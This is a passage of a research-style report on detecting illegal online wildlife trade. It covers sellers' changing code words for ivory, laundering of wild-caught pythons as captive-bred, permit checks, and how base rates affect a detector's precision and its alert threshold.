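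The best repeated measurement comes from China. *Moving Targets* (Xiao and Wang, 2015) describes how TRAFFIC began regularly searching 15 websites for ivory, rhino horn and other products in January 2012, and added more websites over time. TRAFFIC sent the results to the websites' managers, who deleted listings and blocked some of the words sellers used. Sellers switched to new words, which TRAFFIC added to its searches.

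| | Search terms for ivory | Search terms for all products | Products monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| September 2014 | 22 | 64 | 8 |
| December 2016 | 40 | 112 | 9 |
| December 2018 | – | 118 | 9 |

The totals grew partly because TRAFFIC was looking for more products, so the ivory column is a better guide to how quickly new terms appeared. It gained 19 terms in the first 32 months and 18 in the next 27, a fairly steady pace of roughly one every seven weeks.

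This measures when TRAFFIC noticed the terms, which could be long after sellers began using them. The list also includes ordinary names for ivory, and the number of websites rose from 15 to 31, which gave TRAFFIC more places to find new words. Still, the pace seems manageable, because a team that updated its list every two months would miss about one new ivory term between updates, plus any it was slow to discover.

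On eBay, sellers seem to have been under less pressure to change their code words. Alfino and Roberts searched with words from a list that was about three years old and still found plenty of ivory. The two cases fit the simple explanation that sellers replace a code word when it stops working. They are hard to compare, though, because the countries, websites and methods all differ. Lynn and Roberts wrote in 2023 that it was still unknown whether, or how much, wildlife traders change their language in response to better detection.

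Sometimes sellers don't need to replace a code word. Both TRAFFIC reports point out that websites can't block certain code words, including the names of everyday foods, because lawful sellers need them. Such a word can become standard among ivory buyers and stay in use for years. A detector can recognize its coded use only from the rest of the listing. For example, a food name is suspicious next to "carved" and "bangle".

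The last row of the table is harder to interpret. TRAFFIC added only six terms in 2017 and 2018, some of them for new products such as elephant skin, but it also reports that more and more sellers were posting animal emojis, phrases such as "good things", or photographs with no text. There were also fewer listings in which to find new words. The monthly average on the monitored websites fell from 1,499 in 2012–2016 to 406 in 2017–2018, and China's ban on commercial ivory trading took full effect at the end of 2017.

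The argument that sellers must stay findable is strongest on sites such as eBay, where many buyers need a word to type into a search box. It is weaker in a collectors' group, where sellers need to be findable only by existing members. Those members see each new post without searching and can recognise ivory for themselves. Monitors in the two-year count came across most of the Facebook listings that way.

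### Listings without words

Of the 639 posts that Xu, Cai and Mackey found, only one had no text. Five had only a phrase such as "Check it out!", and 21 used an animal emoji in place of a name. Wordless listings may be more common than in these counts, because the researchers found most of their posts by searching for keywords. They also collected the last ten posts from sellers' profiles, which could include a few that the search had missed. TRAFFIC noticed the increase in wordless listings by following sellers' accounts, but gives no figure for their share.

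When a listing has no text, buyers have to rely on the photographs. According to TRAFFIC's 2016 survey, dealers often post high-definition pictures of the texture of ivory to convince buyers that it is real. The same details can help an expert or an image model identify the ivory, and a seller who blurs them may lose customers. This gives image models an advantage over text filters, though the results in the last section show how often they still confuse ivory with bone.

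Buyers' comments can also expose a seller. The 639 Facebook posts had attracted 8,538 comments, about 13 each. On community pages, the researchers classed 5,023 of 5,071 comments as weak signs of interest, but in public groups they found 182 strong signs across 150 posts. TRAFFIC also saw viewers asking for prices under videos of wildlife products, on an app with no way to buy anything. A question about price is good evidence that an item is for sale even if the seller has written nothing, but neither the researchers nor TRAFFIC built a detector that uses such comments.

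Xiao and Wang warn that a seller's photographs may not show the actual goods. GI-TOC recommends searching the web for earlier copies, though a match may reveal a scam rather than hidden wildlife. Some sellers also use goods of doubtful authenticity to attract people. In 2018, TRAFFIC found sellers posting many listings for rhino horn, which is hard to authenticate from photographs, to draw people to their own social media accounts.

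GI-TOC says traffickers may experiment with AI-generated photographs, but it reports no cases. Searching for earlier copies wouldn't expose a newly generated picture. But buyers will want to see the actual carving before they pay for it, so generated pictures are probably more useful to swindlers than to people selling real ivory.

### Starting from known sellers

When sellers' words are unreliable, investigators can monitor their accounts instead. GI-TOC recommends "snowball sampling", starting with accounts known to sell wildlife and checking their contacts and groups for others. Mou's team used a version of this to build its set of ivory tweets. Investigators read everything the accounts post, so they can find listings regardless of what the sellers call their goods. They can also note unfamiliar words as possible additions to the search list.

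TRAFFIC had collected 287 suspicious social media accounts by April 2017, and 58 of them turned out to have posted illegal wildlife products. It checked those 58 twice a month until the end of 2018. The ten busiest posted 65.7% of the listings, so following a few accounts revealed a lot of trade.

Using known sellers to find more ivory would work less well on eBay, where 76% of the sellers in Alfino and Roberts' study had only one ivory item on offer. Lists of accounts also go out of date quickly. Of 58 accounts that TRAFFIC followed in a 2015 survey, only 27 were still selling ivory a year later. Social media companies had suspended 16 of them, and the other 15 had stopped selling ivory. Snowballing finds people through their connections, so it can also miss a dealer who works alone.

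### Finding words in unusual contexts

Zhu and colleagues developed a way to discover new code words from the sentences around them. Applied to ivory, with "postcard" as an invented code word, it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect listings that openly use "ivory" or another known term, and replace the term with a gap. One might become "Carved ___ bangle, fine grain, slight yellowing" and another "Beautiful ___, fast postage".
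2. Discard the second listing, because almost anything could fill its gap.
3. Ask a language model that has also trained on the site's own listings to fill the gaps that remain.
4. Rank the words it suggests. "Bone" and "wood" are unsurprising. If "postcard" also ranks highly, somebody should look at the listings that use it.

A second program then estimates which forbidden item each code word stands for. Neither step requires people to label any examples.

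Zhu and colleagues tested the method on slang for drugs, weapons and sex. At best, eight or nine of its top 20 suggestions were real euphemisms. That is far too inaccurate for automatic blocking but quite good for a list that a person will check. The method also found some euphemisms that weren't on the researchers' own lists.

This method was not tested on wildlife, where it would have two weaknesses. It needs sentences in which people still use the forbidden word, and a site that blocks "ivory" will have few of those, though older listings or another site could supply them. It would also struggle when sellers name a false material. "Postcard" stands out in a description of a bangle, but "bone" fits because people do carve bangles from bone, so only the photographs can distinguish a bone bangle from an ivory one.

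### Labelling again and again

A classifier becomes less accurate as sellers change their language, and the people using it may not notice. Suppose a site has 100 ivory listings a month, and its classifier finds 80 of them in January. Each month after that, sellers switch to a word it doesn't recognize in 5% of the listings it would otherwise have caught. By July it finds only about 59 (80 × 0.95⁶).

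Recall has fallen from 80% to 59%, but precision only from 80% to 75%. A team that checks only the alerts will see that most are still correct and that the monthly number has dropped from 100 to 79. It could easily conclude that there is less ivory on the site. GI-TOC warns that classifiers can "silently degrade" in this way when a market changes.

A team can find out which disguised listings its classifier misses only by labeling some recent listings that the classifier didn't flag. A random sample best represents the market, but it may contain hardly any ivory. Checking recent posts from known sellers or searching for an object such as netsuke will turn up much more, though neither method represents the whole market. The team can then retrain the classifier on the listings it missed.

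In Singapore, WWF deployed an AI tool called Cyber Spotter in 2023 to help more than 400 volunteers check online shops for illegal wildlife products. China Daily reports that staff regularly add new code words and that the tool is about 90% accurate. That figure doesn't measure how much disguised wildlife the tool finds, or how quickly its accuracy would fall without the updates.

### Can LLMs see through the disguise?

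There appears to be no published test of LLMs on disguised wildlife listings, and existing scores are weak evidence of how well LLMs would find them. In Antala and colleagues' test of ivory posts, a search for "ivory" found 92% of the 26 sale posts, so only about two avoided the word. Barbosa and colleagues built their collections by searching for species names, so sellers who avoided those names are probably missing from their test data too.

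Current multimodal models would probably help, because they can compare a listing's text with its photograph and read words that the seller has put in the picture. Someone can also add a new code word to a model's instructions in a minute.

A model may have learned some code words from reports in its training data. Website managers have had more time to block these words than newer ones, and sellers have had more time to replace them.

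## Telling illegal listings from legal ones, including captive-bred animals

A detector can identify a disguised item, but knowing the animal or material rarely settles whether the sale is legal. In the search of 148 marketplaces that found so many shark trophies, the most common products came from the shortfin mako, with 113 listings. Mongabay describes the mako as an endangered species in CITES Appendix II, but the search took place in spring 2018, before the mako's inclusion took effect in November 2019. When sellers posted those products, CITES didn't restrict their sale, even to buyers abroad.

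Of the 546 products, 251 came from endangered species and another 47 from critically endangered ones. These categories describe a species' risk of extinction and don't by themselves make a sale illegal. Fishing crews kill sharks mainly for meat, and the jaws are a by-product that people may sell unless a particular law prohibits it. The legality of some other listings looks more doubtful, including products from 18 Appendix I species, such as a mounted jaguar for $11,000. Even the jaguar might have been legal to sell within one country, depending on national law and when the seller acquired it.

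### What a listing can show

| Fact | Why it matters | What a listing can show |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Determines which rules apply | Often visible, less so in carved or processed goods |
| Wild or captive-bred | Many laws allow sales only of captive-bred animals | The seller's word |
| Age of an object | Old ivory may be exempt | The seller's word and some clues in the photograph |
| Date of acquisition | Goods acquired before a species gained protection may be exempt | The seller's word |
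| Permit or certificate | Some sales are illegal without one | A number or a scan, which only the issuing authority can confirm |
| Seller's location | Determines which national law applies | Usually a town or country, if the seller is truthful |
| Buyer's location | Determines whether the sale crosses a border | Nothing before the sale, though shipping options give a hint |

Sellers' claims are least reliable about an animal's origin. *Searching the web builds fuller picture of arachnid trade*, a study of spiders and scorpions, notes that selling sites don't require sellers to state origin. Sellers who do state it probably lean towards "captive", partly because of the law and partly because buyers worry about disease. About 70% of the animals in the US import records that the study used came from the wild, which is a reason not to treat "captive-bred" in a listing as evidence. The 70% figure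 can't be applied directly to tarantulas advertised online as "captive-bred", because import records leave out animals bred inside the United States.

The law of the animal's home country can matter too, and a listing almost never reveals whether the seller's supplier broke it. Most reptile and amphibian species aren't in any CITES appendix, according to the European Commission's *Reframing the exotic pet trade in Europe* (2026), but their home countries may still forbid catching or exporting them. Humane World for Animals' *Legal loopholes make EU a prime destination for stolen wildlife trade* gives the example of the giant bronze gecko from the Seychelles, and quotes campaigners who say that smugglers sell such animals openly in the EU because EU law has no rule against it. The seller may therefore be committing no offence where the listing appears, even if the animal was caught or exported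 illegally.

### One photograph, three sales

Suppose three people in Germany post identical listings, with a photograph of a young green tree python and the title "Green tree python, captive-bred, €400". The species is in CITES Appendix II, and EU law allows its sale within the EU only if the seller can prove the animal was acquired lawfully.

Anna hatched her snake at home and has import papers for its parents and a dated record of the clutch. Ben bought his from a friend who had bred it but kept no records. Carla bought hers from a farm in Jakarta, with an Indonesian export permit and an EU import permit that both describe it as captive-bred. She doesn't know that a collector actually caught it on the Indonesian island of Biak.

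| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the snake born in captivity? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the seller have papers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the sale lawful? | Yes | No | No, because the permits rest on a false statement |
| Software that flags protected species | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Software that flags missing papers | Passes it | Flags it | Passes it |

Software that recognises the species treats all three alike. Image models that look for captive settings would too, since all three snakes live in glass tanks. Checking for papers works better for Anna, but it flags Ben, whose snake did not reduce the wild population, and clears Carla.

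The photograph offers few further clues. A wild-caught snake may be thin or scarred, but a seller can photograph a healthy one. The listing's text can also mislead. Green tree pythons vary by region, and collectors prize these "locality types", so a breeder may write "Biak" to describe a snake whose ancestors came from the island. A text classifier that has learned to associate Biak with poaching would flag that breeder's listing.

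### Source codes and breeders' papers

CITES permits record an animal's origin with a one-letter source code. These are the codes that matter most here:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Taken from the wild |
| R | Ranched: taken from the wild as an egg or a young animal that would probably have died before adulthood, then raised in captivity |
| F | Born in captivity, but without meeting the full definition of captive-bred |
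| C | Captive-bred: born in captivity to parents that mated there, using methods that can demonstrably produce a second generation |
| D | An Appendix I animal bred for sale at a facility registered with CITES |
| O | Acquired before CITES covered the species |

The codes are stricter than everyday language. If a pregnant python from the wild lays her eggs at a farm, the hatchlings are born in captivity but don't qualify for code C, because their parents mated in the wild. A hobbyist might still call them captive-bred in good faith. Reptile keepers also use their own abbreviations, such as CB for captive-bred, CH for captive-hatched and WC for wild-caught. A language model can easily learn these, and sellers who write "WC" are probably telling the truth, but "CB" doesn't prove that an animal was bred in captivity.

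Traffickers have a reason to fake the captive-bred label. CITES treats Appendix I animals from registered facilities (code D) as if they were in Appendix II, so they can be sold commercially abroad with a permit. C4ADS's *Claws for Concern* (2026) explains that a captive-bred label can also let a breeding certificate replace the usual permit.

The codes appear on papers for crossing a border, but each country has its own system for domestic sales. In the EU and the UK, anyone selling an animal or product from the most strictly protected species generally needs an Article 10 certificate, named after an article of the EU's wildlife trade regulation. A missing certificate can be enough for the police to act, regardless of how the animal died. ShootingUK's *Taxidermy licence* (2026) reports that Essex Police seized a stuffed goshawk because someone had offered it online without one.

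Other systems require much less. Australia relies on honour-based reporting to ensure that pet reptiles come from captivity, according to Meagher, Cincotta and colleagues (2026) in *Detect and Trace*.

Photographs don't generally show whether an animal was bred in captivity or taken from the wild, but birds are a partial exception. Breeders slide a closed metal ring over a chick's foot in its first days, and the ring no longer fits over the foot of a grown bird. An image model could check for a ring. A ring supports a claim of captive breeding, although people sometimes force oversized rings onto wild birds.

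### Laundering through breeding farms

Indonesia protects wild green tree pythons and allows the export of only captive-bred ones. The biologists Jessica Lyons and Daniel Natusch followed the trade from the forests of Indonesian New Guinea and nearby islands to farms in Jakarta, and estimated that 80% of the exported snakes were wild-caught (Mongabay, *Snake laundering rampant in the Indonesian reptile export market*, 2011).

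That percentage depends partly on what traders told them. *Green python Morelia viridis*, a later paper for CITES (Waller and Lichtschein, 2015), gives the underlying figures. Lyons and Natusch made 94 visits to 13 traders between August 2009 and April 2011 and recorded 4,229 wild-caught pythons. From the traders' monthly estimates, they put the total at 5,337 a year. More than half of that estimate comes from a single trader on Biak.

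Even without the traders' estimates, the evidence is strong. The wild snakes on record average about 2,500 a year, while worldwide trade averaged roughly 4,000 a year, all with code C. Some of the wild snakes surely died on the way (the researchers saw hundreds that were sick, starving or dead), and others may have stayed in Indonesia, but none could legally leave the country as wild-caught. The exact share is uncertain and describes the trade of 15 years ago, so the 80% is not a reliable estimate for pythons on sale today.

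TRAFFIC's *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU* drew on visits to every registered breeding facility in Indonesia. For most companies and most species, the commercial breeding described in their paperwork didn't appear to take place.

A farm's official quota can make it easier to sell wild-caught animals as captive-bred. In *Biological parameters used in setting captive-breeding quotas for Indonesia's breeding facilities*, Janssen and Chng examined the assumptions about reproduction behind those quotas. A captive green tree python lays about one clutch of 10 to 30 eggs a year. Suppose a farm has 100 females that each produce 15 healthy young a year, or 1,500 in total. If officials assume 30 young per female, the farm's quota is 3,000, and it can sell 1,500 wild snakes with genuine papers.

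Detecting this requires counting the females at each farm, because national totals can look plausible. At 20 surviving young per clutch, 200 females could supply all 4,000 snakes traded each year.

Trade records show a shift towards captive-bred animals, but it is hard to tell how much of it is real. *Status and trends in the international wildlife trade in Chameleons* found that reported trade in wild chameleons fell between 2000 and 2019 while trade in captive-bred ones rose. *Saur and decline* found a similar change among agamids, the lizard family that includes bearded dragons, although 62% of all lizards imported into the United States from 2000 to 2022 still came from the wild. The change is probably real for bearded dragons, which breed readily in captivity, but traders relabelling wild animals as captive-bred would produce the same trend.

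Sellers can also launder wildlife by misstating the species instead of falsely claiming that the animal was bred in captivity. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2025) describes leather sellers in Mexico who offer pangolin skin as pirarucu, a large fish with similar scales, and also pirarucu as pangolin. Selling pangolin as pirarucu hides a protected animal, while selling pirarucu as pangolin is more likely to cheat the buyer. Once a tannery has processed the skin, its origin is difficult to trace.

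Waller and Lichtschein suggest that Indonesia could legalise a limited catch of wild pythons, since trade at its 2015 level didn't threaten the species overall. Exporters could then honestly declare these snakes as wild-caught (code W). The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that hobbyists prefer captive-bred snakes because they tend to be healthier, so sellers would still have a reason to pass off wild snakes as captive-bred.

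### Lawful breeders

Breeders like Anna have more reason than most to want laundering stopped. Lyons and Natusch found that breeding green tree pythons cost more than laundering wild ones, so honest breeders have to compete with cheaper snakes that are also labelled captive-bred. They also thought some dealers abroad didn't know they were buying wild animals, so a system that punishes everyone who sells a laundered snake will punish some people who checked the papers and believed them.

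Detection can harm lawful sellers in two ways. A moderator may remove a listing that the site's rules allow, for example because software mistook a common species for a protected one. Whether the seller can reverse this false positive depends on the appeals process. The site may also ban the whole category. Meta has long barred listings for live animals on Facebook Marketplace, even when the sale is legal. If its software removes Anna's python listing, the removal is correct under Meta's policy, so Meta would have no reason to record it as a mistake.

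Rules for animal products can be just as broad. Gumtree told Mongabay that it doesn't allow the sale of animal parts. eBay bars products from species that US law lists as endangered or threatened and from species in Appendix I, and repeat offenders risk permanent suspension. A small breeder with one clutch a year could lose most of that year's buyers if they lost their account.

Broad bans spare the platform from judging papers it can't verify, and they would stop Carla's sale as well as Anna's. But they may also make detection harder. The primate dealers described earlier disguised sales as adoptions to get round such rules, and a lawful breeder facing the same ban has the same incentive. If both write "rehoming fee", the phrase no longer helps to distinguish them.

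None of the detection studies described so far measured how often a tool flags lawful breeders. The nearest figure is for antiques, where the 2015 classifier that used prices and bids flagged 44 (4.7%) of the 945 listings that experts hadn't marked as suspect. Many of those listings weren't for ivory, so the rate for lawful ivory could be quite different. eBay says it blocked about a million potential violations of its wildlife rules in 2024, but that count doesn't show how many of the sellers had broken any law.

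Kulkarni and Di Minin trained their pet-trade image models to recognise animals for sale, so a lawful breeder's photograph counts as a correct detection. Their results therefore couldn't show how often detectors wrongly flag lawful breeders. Measuring that would require a sample of breeders whose papers an authority had already checked. Researchers could run those breeders' listings through a detector and count the flags, and a platform could count how many of its past removals were those breeders' listings.

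### Ivory without papers

Since January 2022, the EU has allowed the sale of worked elephant ivory within its borders only if the ivory dates from before 1947 or is part of a musical instrument from before 1975. The seller needs a certificate in both cases, so ivory is a good test of whether a missing certificate can identify illegal listings.

IFAW has commissioned or carried out two surveys since then. *The elephant in the net* (Pimont, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, in which researchers spent 23 days in 2023 searching in seven countries. They found 1,330 items that were or appeared to be ivory, on 831 listings. IFAW carried out the second survey, covering April to June 2026, with the German group Pro Wildlife. IFAW's *Most ivory offered online in the EU lacks evidence of legality* announces the main result, and *Marfil online en España* (Rueda, 2026) gives the details.

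| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings examined | 831 | 122 |
| With verifiable evidence of legality | 75 (9%) | 34 (28%) |
| Without it | 756 (91%) | 88 (72%) |

(The 2024 report contains another 72%, which is the share of listings whose sellers mentioned legality in any way, such as by writing "antique" or "CITES". Only one in eight of those sellers backed it up.)

The share of listings with evidence appears to have tripled, but the second survey was much smaller and replaced Italy with Poland. It also probably gave more weight to Belgium, where sellers show papers unusually often. In Belgium, 52% of listings had evidence in 2023 and 79% in 2026. When the six countries covered by both surveys are weighted equally, the average share rises from about 15% to 31%. That suggests some real improvement, though with fewer than 20 listings per country on average, it could still be partly chance.

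Software that searches ivory listings for a certificate number can't tell why one is missing. The seller may have a certificate but not have mentioned it. The object may be a real antique whose owner never applied for a certificate, which makes the sale unlawful but has nothing to do with recent poaching. Or the ivory may be too new to sell legally at all.

Antique dealers emphasise the second possibility. CINOA, an international federation of art and antique dealers' associations, told the European Commission in *Seizure Data, Enforcement, and Misconceptions Surrounding Legal Ivory Markets* (2025) that an otherwise lawful antique offered without the right permit isn't a sign of trafficking in newly poached ivory. It thinks many sellers misunderstand complicated rules. CINOA was responding to a CITES document about seizures rather than to IFAW, but the argument applies to both.

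IFAW's own data partly support this. Of the 831 listings in 2023, 129 were for miniature paintings, largely from the 18th and 19th centuries. Details such as Georgian dress can show that a painting is not a product of modern poaching, even if the seller has no certificate.

CINOA's use of seizure figures is less convincing. It notes that six EU countries made 451 ivory seizures on their own territory between 2022 and 2025, while other countries made only 45 seizures linked to them. CINOA takes this to mean that most offences were domestic paperwork problems. But the 451 figure includes any seizure made inside the country, so a smuggled tusk that customs officers found at Frankfurt airport would count. CINOA concedes that it can't confirm its explanation without knowing the age and form of the ivory.

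Evidence about age is much worse for the sellers. For the 2026 survey, independent experts assessed 54 carved objects and concluded that 52 dated from after 1947. Some showed signs of artificial ageing, such as deliberate stains, and others had marks from modern tools. But the experts worked only from photographs and descriptions, and earlier research on netsuke shows how much two people can disagree about ivory in pictures.

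A laboratory test from 2018 avoids that problem. The campaign group Avaaz arranged for 109 pieces of ivory to be bought in ten European countries, as Earth League International's *Illegal Ivory trade in Europe* (2018) describes, and sent them to Oxford University for radiocarbon dating. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s left extra radiocarbon in the air, which makes ivory that grew afterwards fairly easy to recognise. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that nearly 75% of the pieces were fake antiques and that 19% came from elephants alive in the 1990s or 2000s.

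Radiocarbon dating shows when the ivory grew, not when the elephant died or when somebody carved the tusk. The test can disprove a seller's claim about when a piece was carved, since ivory that grew in 1980 can't be part of a carving from 1930, but it can't confirm the claim because a carver can work an old tusk today. The buyers chose the pieces for variety, so the 75% figure isn't an estimate for the whole market.

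The dealers are right that missing papers don't prove trafficking, but the radiocarbon results make it hard to believe that most "antiques" sold without papers are legal. It makes sense for a platform to respond to a missing certificate by asking the seller for one. The strength of this evidence also depends on the country. Most ivory listings in Australia show no proof of legality either, according to ATC News' *More than $1 million in elephant ivory advertised online in Australia* (2026), but Australia has no domestic ivory ban, so missing proof is much weaker evidence of an offence there.

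### Could software check the proof?

The simplest remedy is a form that requires a permit number before certain listings can be published. This would help with sellers like Ben and those who have a certificate but forget to mention it. The form would need to apply the right rules for each species and country, or it would require papers that don't exist, for example from someone selling a gecko that CITES doesn't cover. Sellers could also invent numbers or copy them from other listings. Software can catch some copying by flagging, for example, a permit for two animals that appears on five listings, but to catch invented numbers it has to check them against an official register.

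Few countries have a public register for verifying permits. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that Uganda has a public website for this but South Africa doesn't. The public CITES trade database contains no permit numbers or company names. A register could keep breeders' details private by taking a permit number, species and seller and reporting only whether they match.

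Even then, a match would prove only that an authority issued the permit. C4ADS traces a 2024 shipment of two tigers from South Africa to a centre in Uganda. The import permit is on Uganda's website and describes the tigers as captive-bred. The centre's founder had been convicted in a wildlife smuggling case in New Zealand, and nobody can check the tigers' parentage from public records. The trade may well be legal, and C4ADS found no charges or convictions against the exporter. But a marketplace that looked up the permit would not learn about the founder's conviction or the tigers' parentage, and it would approve Carla's python in the same way.

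Better evidence has to come from the farm or the animal. Lyons and Natusch proposed that breeders keep the eggshells of the snakes they sell. This would make it harder for a farm with 1,500 eggs to sell 3,000 snakes, though shells from a wild-caught pregnant female look the same as any others. A register of each farm's breeding females and sales could also help identify farms that sell more young than their animals can produce. Checking the register seems a promising job for software because it requires no photographs or guesses about individual snakes.

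Physical tests of origin are improving. In 2015, Waller and Lichtschein wrote that no technique could distinguish wild green tree pythons from captive-bred ones. Meagher and colleagues have since tried a portable X-ray device on seized Australian lizards. It measures chemical elements at the base of the tail in about a minute, without harming the animal, and a model uses the measurements to estimate whether the lizard came from the wild. Reported accuracy is 81% for common blue-tongues and 83% for shinglebacks.

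The device's result is useful alongside other evidence, but not enough to accuse a breeder. Suppose inspectors test 100 blue-tongues, 20 of them wild, and the device is right 81% of the time for both groups. It would identify about 16 of the wild lizards and wrongly label about 15 of the captive-bred ones as wild. It also works only for species with their own trained model, and someone must have the animal in hand. For online listings, such tests could be used for spot checks on large sellers or on animals that investigators buy.

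A more radical option is to change the law so that identifying the species settles more cases. The European Commission's *Study on the need for, added value of and feasibility of introducing…* (2026) examines a "positive list" for pets, under which people could keep or sell only species that officials had assessed and approved. An image model that recognised an unlisted gecko would then have found a probable offence, whether the animal was wild-caught or captive-bred. The study is exploratory and doesn't support a legislative proposal. A positive list also wouldn't show where an animal of an approved species came from, so if officials approved green tree pythons, Carla's listing would still look exactly like Anna's.

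## Testing a detector and setting its alert threshold

Most published scores for wildlife detectors come from test sets in which the target is far more common than on a real site. A tool's recall may stay about the same on a real site, but its precision usually falls, sometimes to less than a tenth of the published figure. Anyone setting up alerts needs a rough estimate of this drop, because it determines how many people are needed to review the alerts.

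### From a test score to a real site

Precision depends on the base rate (*b*), the recall (*r*) and the *false positive rate* (*f*), which is the share of irrelevant listings that the tool flags anyway. Among *N* listings, *N* × *b* are relevant, and the tool flags *N* × *b* × *r* of those. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are irrelevant, and it flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so *N* cancels out:

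precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Barbosa and colleagues give enough figures to apply the formula to their LTS classifier for animal products, a small text model trained on an LLM's labels. It had a recall of 0.792 and a precision of 0.842, and it correctly rejected 96.2% of the irrelevant listings, so *f* is 0.038. Solving the formula for *b* shows that about 20% of the test listings must have been relevant. All the published scores are consistent with a test of 500 listings in which the classifier flagged 80 of 101 relevant listings and 15 of 399 irrelevant ones.

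In the group's earlier crawl, about 5% of the listings seemed relevant. A study of Philippine species, described below, found 0.34%. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to 100,000 listings at each base rate.

| | Like the test set | Like the crawl | Like the Philippine posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Relevant listings | 20,000 | 5,000 | 340 |
| Correctly flagged | 15,840 | 3,960 | 269 |
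| Wrongly flagged | 3,040 | 3,610 | 3,787 |
| Precision | 84% | 52% | 7% |
| F1 score | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes across the table. Precision collapses because there is less and less to find.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a listing is relevant by *r* / *f*, or about 21. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to slightly better than even. At 0.34%, they start at 1 to 293, and a flag raises them to only about 1 to 14.

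All this assumes the error rates stay the same, which they may not. A large crawl contains plenty of listings for things like vacuum cleaners and T-shirts, which are easy to reject and would lower the false positive rate. It also contains sites and languages the classifier hasn't seen, which would probably raise the rate. The last column is the most speculative, because the classifier was trained on shop listings and the collection in that column includes a lot of social media posts.

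The target here also includes animal products that are sold legally. If one in ten of the animal products were sold illegally, and the tool found those as easily as the rest, only about 5% of the alerts in the middle column would concern an illegal sale, and many of the others would concern lawful sellers.

Some measures, such as the area under the curve (AUC), hide the problem because they don't depend on the base rate. Stringham and colleagues tested classifiers on requests to buy a bird, which made up about 5% of the advertisements in their data. The two best classifiers had an AUC above 0.98 but an F1 score of only about 0.77.

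### What 1.47 million posts contained

The 0.34% comes from *Online wildlife trade in species of conservation concern*. In mid-2021, its researchers searched Google and four social media sites for 156 Philippine animals and plants, which the country's wildlife authority had picked from its seizure records. They used each species' scientific, English and local names, alone and with 19 trade words such as "price" and the Filipino "presyo".

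A simple filter then scored every post. A species name added 0.5 points, and each trade word added another 0.5/19. A person checked any post that scored above 0.5, so in practice a post needed a species name and at least one trade word to reach review.

| | Posts collected | Passed the filter | Real offers | Base rate | Filter's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 253,940 | 97,773 | 4,546 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
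| Twitter | 794,784 | 5,587 | 288 | 0.036% | 5.2% |
| YouTube | 95,182 | 320 | 42 | 0.044% | 13% |
| Flickr | 55,225 | 1,050 | 9 | 0.016% | 0.9% |
| TikTok | 271,156 | 1,207 | 13 | 0.005% | 1.1% |
| **Total** | **1,470,287** | **105,937** | **4,898** | **0.33%** | **4.6%** |

(The study rounds the total to about 5,000, which gives 0.34%. For Google, the researchers checked a random 15% of the pages that passed and scaled up the result, so that count could be off by about 300 either way.)

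The base rate among the Google results was about 50 times the rate on Twitter. With the LTS classifier's error rates, precision would be about 28% on the Google results and under 1% on Twitter. A team therefore needs a base rate for each site it monitors, because an average like 0.34% may not match the rate on any of them.

The results make a strong case for checking posts by hand, because anyone relying on the filter alone would have reported a trade mainly in animals. Animals accounted for 80% of the posts collected and 76% of those that passed the filter, but only 16% of the real offers. The rest of the offers were for plants. By those shares, about 1% of the animal posts that passed the filter were real offers, compared with 16% of the plant posts. The hawksbill turtle had the most posts of any species, over 80,000, but the reticulated python was the only animal among the 15 most traded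 species.

Many of the false matches occurred because some species share a name with a brand or a place, "sale" is also a Spanish word unrelated to selling, and people who want to stop the turtle trade also discuss it.

The 0.34% is also a minimum. The researchers don't report checking any of the 1.36 million posts that the filter discarded. If one in 1,000 of those was a real offer, the true total would be more than a quarter higher.

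### Choosing the threshold

A classifier gives each listing a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more of the listings the classifier is meant to find but also produces more false positives. The best setting depends mostly on who reads the alerts and what happens next.

Reviewers' time is usually the tightest limit. Stringham's team labelled 161 advertisements an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At that rate, reading 100,000 listings takes about 620 hours. In the Philippine study, a check took from one second to two minutes. The next table shows how much reviewing time three thresholds would save at a base rate of 0.34%. The middle row uses the LTS figures, and the other two rows are invented.

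| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Found | False positives | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 306 | 9,966 | 3% | 64 |
| Middle | 79.2% | 3.8% | 269 | 3,787 | 7% | 25 |
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 170 | 498 | 25% | 4 |

At the middle threshold, precision is only 7%, but reviewers would find nearly 11 relevant listings an hour, compared with about one every two hours if they read listings at random. That makes the detector very useful to a researcher or a campaign group. It would be far too inaccurate for a site that removes flagged listings automatically, because 14 of every 15 removals would be wrong.

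To choose a threshold, a team can compare how much time each additional find takes. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 99 finds and 21 hours of work, or about 13 minutes per find. Moving from the middle to the low one adds only 37 finds and takes another 39 hours, or about an hour per find. A team should lower its threshold until another find takes more time than it is worth. If the team runs out of hours before then, it can sort the alerts by score and read the highest first.

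For automatic removal, the cost of each kind of error sets the threshold. Suppose a listing has probability *p* of being in the target, wrongly removing a listing does harm *F*, and wrongly leaving one up does harm *M*. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Removal is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 90% if removing a lawful breeder's listing does nine times as much harm as missing an illegal one, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. People will disagree about *F* and *M*, but writing down even rough values is better than accepting the software's default threshold.

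The formula needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Even a score that was accurate on the test set has to be adjusted if the site has a different base rate. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which 20% of listings were relevant, and it gives a new listing an 80% probability of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 5% of listings are relevant, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4, so the listing's odds have to be multiplied by 4/19, which gives a probability of about 46%. At a base rate of 0.34%, the probability would be about 5%.

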